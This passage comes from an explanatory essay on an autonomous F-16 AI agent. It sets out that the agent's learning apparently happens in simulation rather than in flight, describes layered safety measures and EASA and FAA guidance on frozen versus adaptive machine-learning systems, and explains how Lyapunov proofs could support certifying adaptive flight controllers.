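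This agent probably does not learn in flight. Aerospace America reports that the programme trained its agents through thousands of hours of simulation. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes engineers who study simulated missions and recommend changes to the developers. On the earlier X-62, the Air Force Research Laboratory could update agents from flight data and fly them again within hours. These accounts all place the learning in simulation or between flights. None mentions weights changing in the air, although none explicitly rules it out.

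If the weights are fixed, there is no learning transient on the aircraft, and safety depends on other layers. King describes ground tests to confirm that the agent stays within its flight envelope whatever commands it receives. The pilot is another layer, but can only catch failures that develop slowly. An error in the broom grows twentyfold in a second, so if the trouble began at a tilt of 0.1, a pilot who needed one second to react would take over at a tilt of 2. DARPA notes that the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged, which suggests that the existing flight controls still handle the fast stabilisation.

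Aviation regulators have also started with systems that stop learning before they enter service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap treats assurance of "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, as a separate problem from assurance of "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Neither document sets out how to approve a controller that changes its own parameters in flight.

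A Lyapunov proof provides part of the information an authority would want about such a controller. It covers every parameter value the adaptive law can reach, so nobody has to approve each update separately.

The applicant would still have to turn the proof into numbers: a range for each unknown parameter, a limit on the model error, and a resulting bound in degrees or feet that is within the aircraft's limits. The quadrotor's 54 degrees would not pass. Tests would then have to show that the real aircraft satisfies the assumptions, including those about delay, actuator limits and the direction in which each control surface acts.
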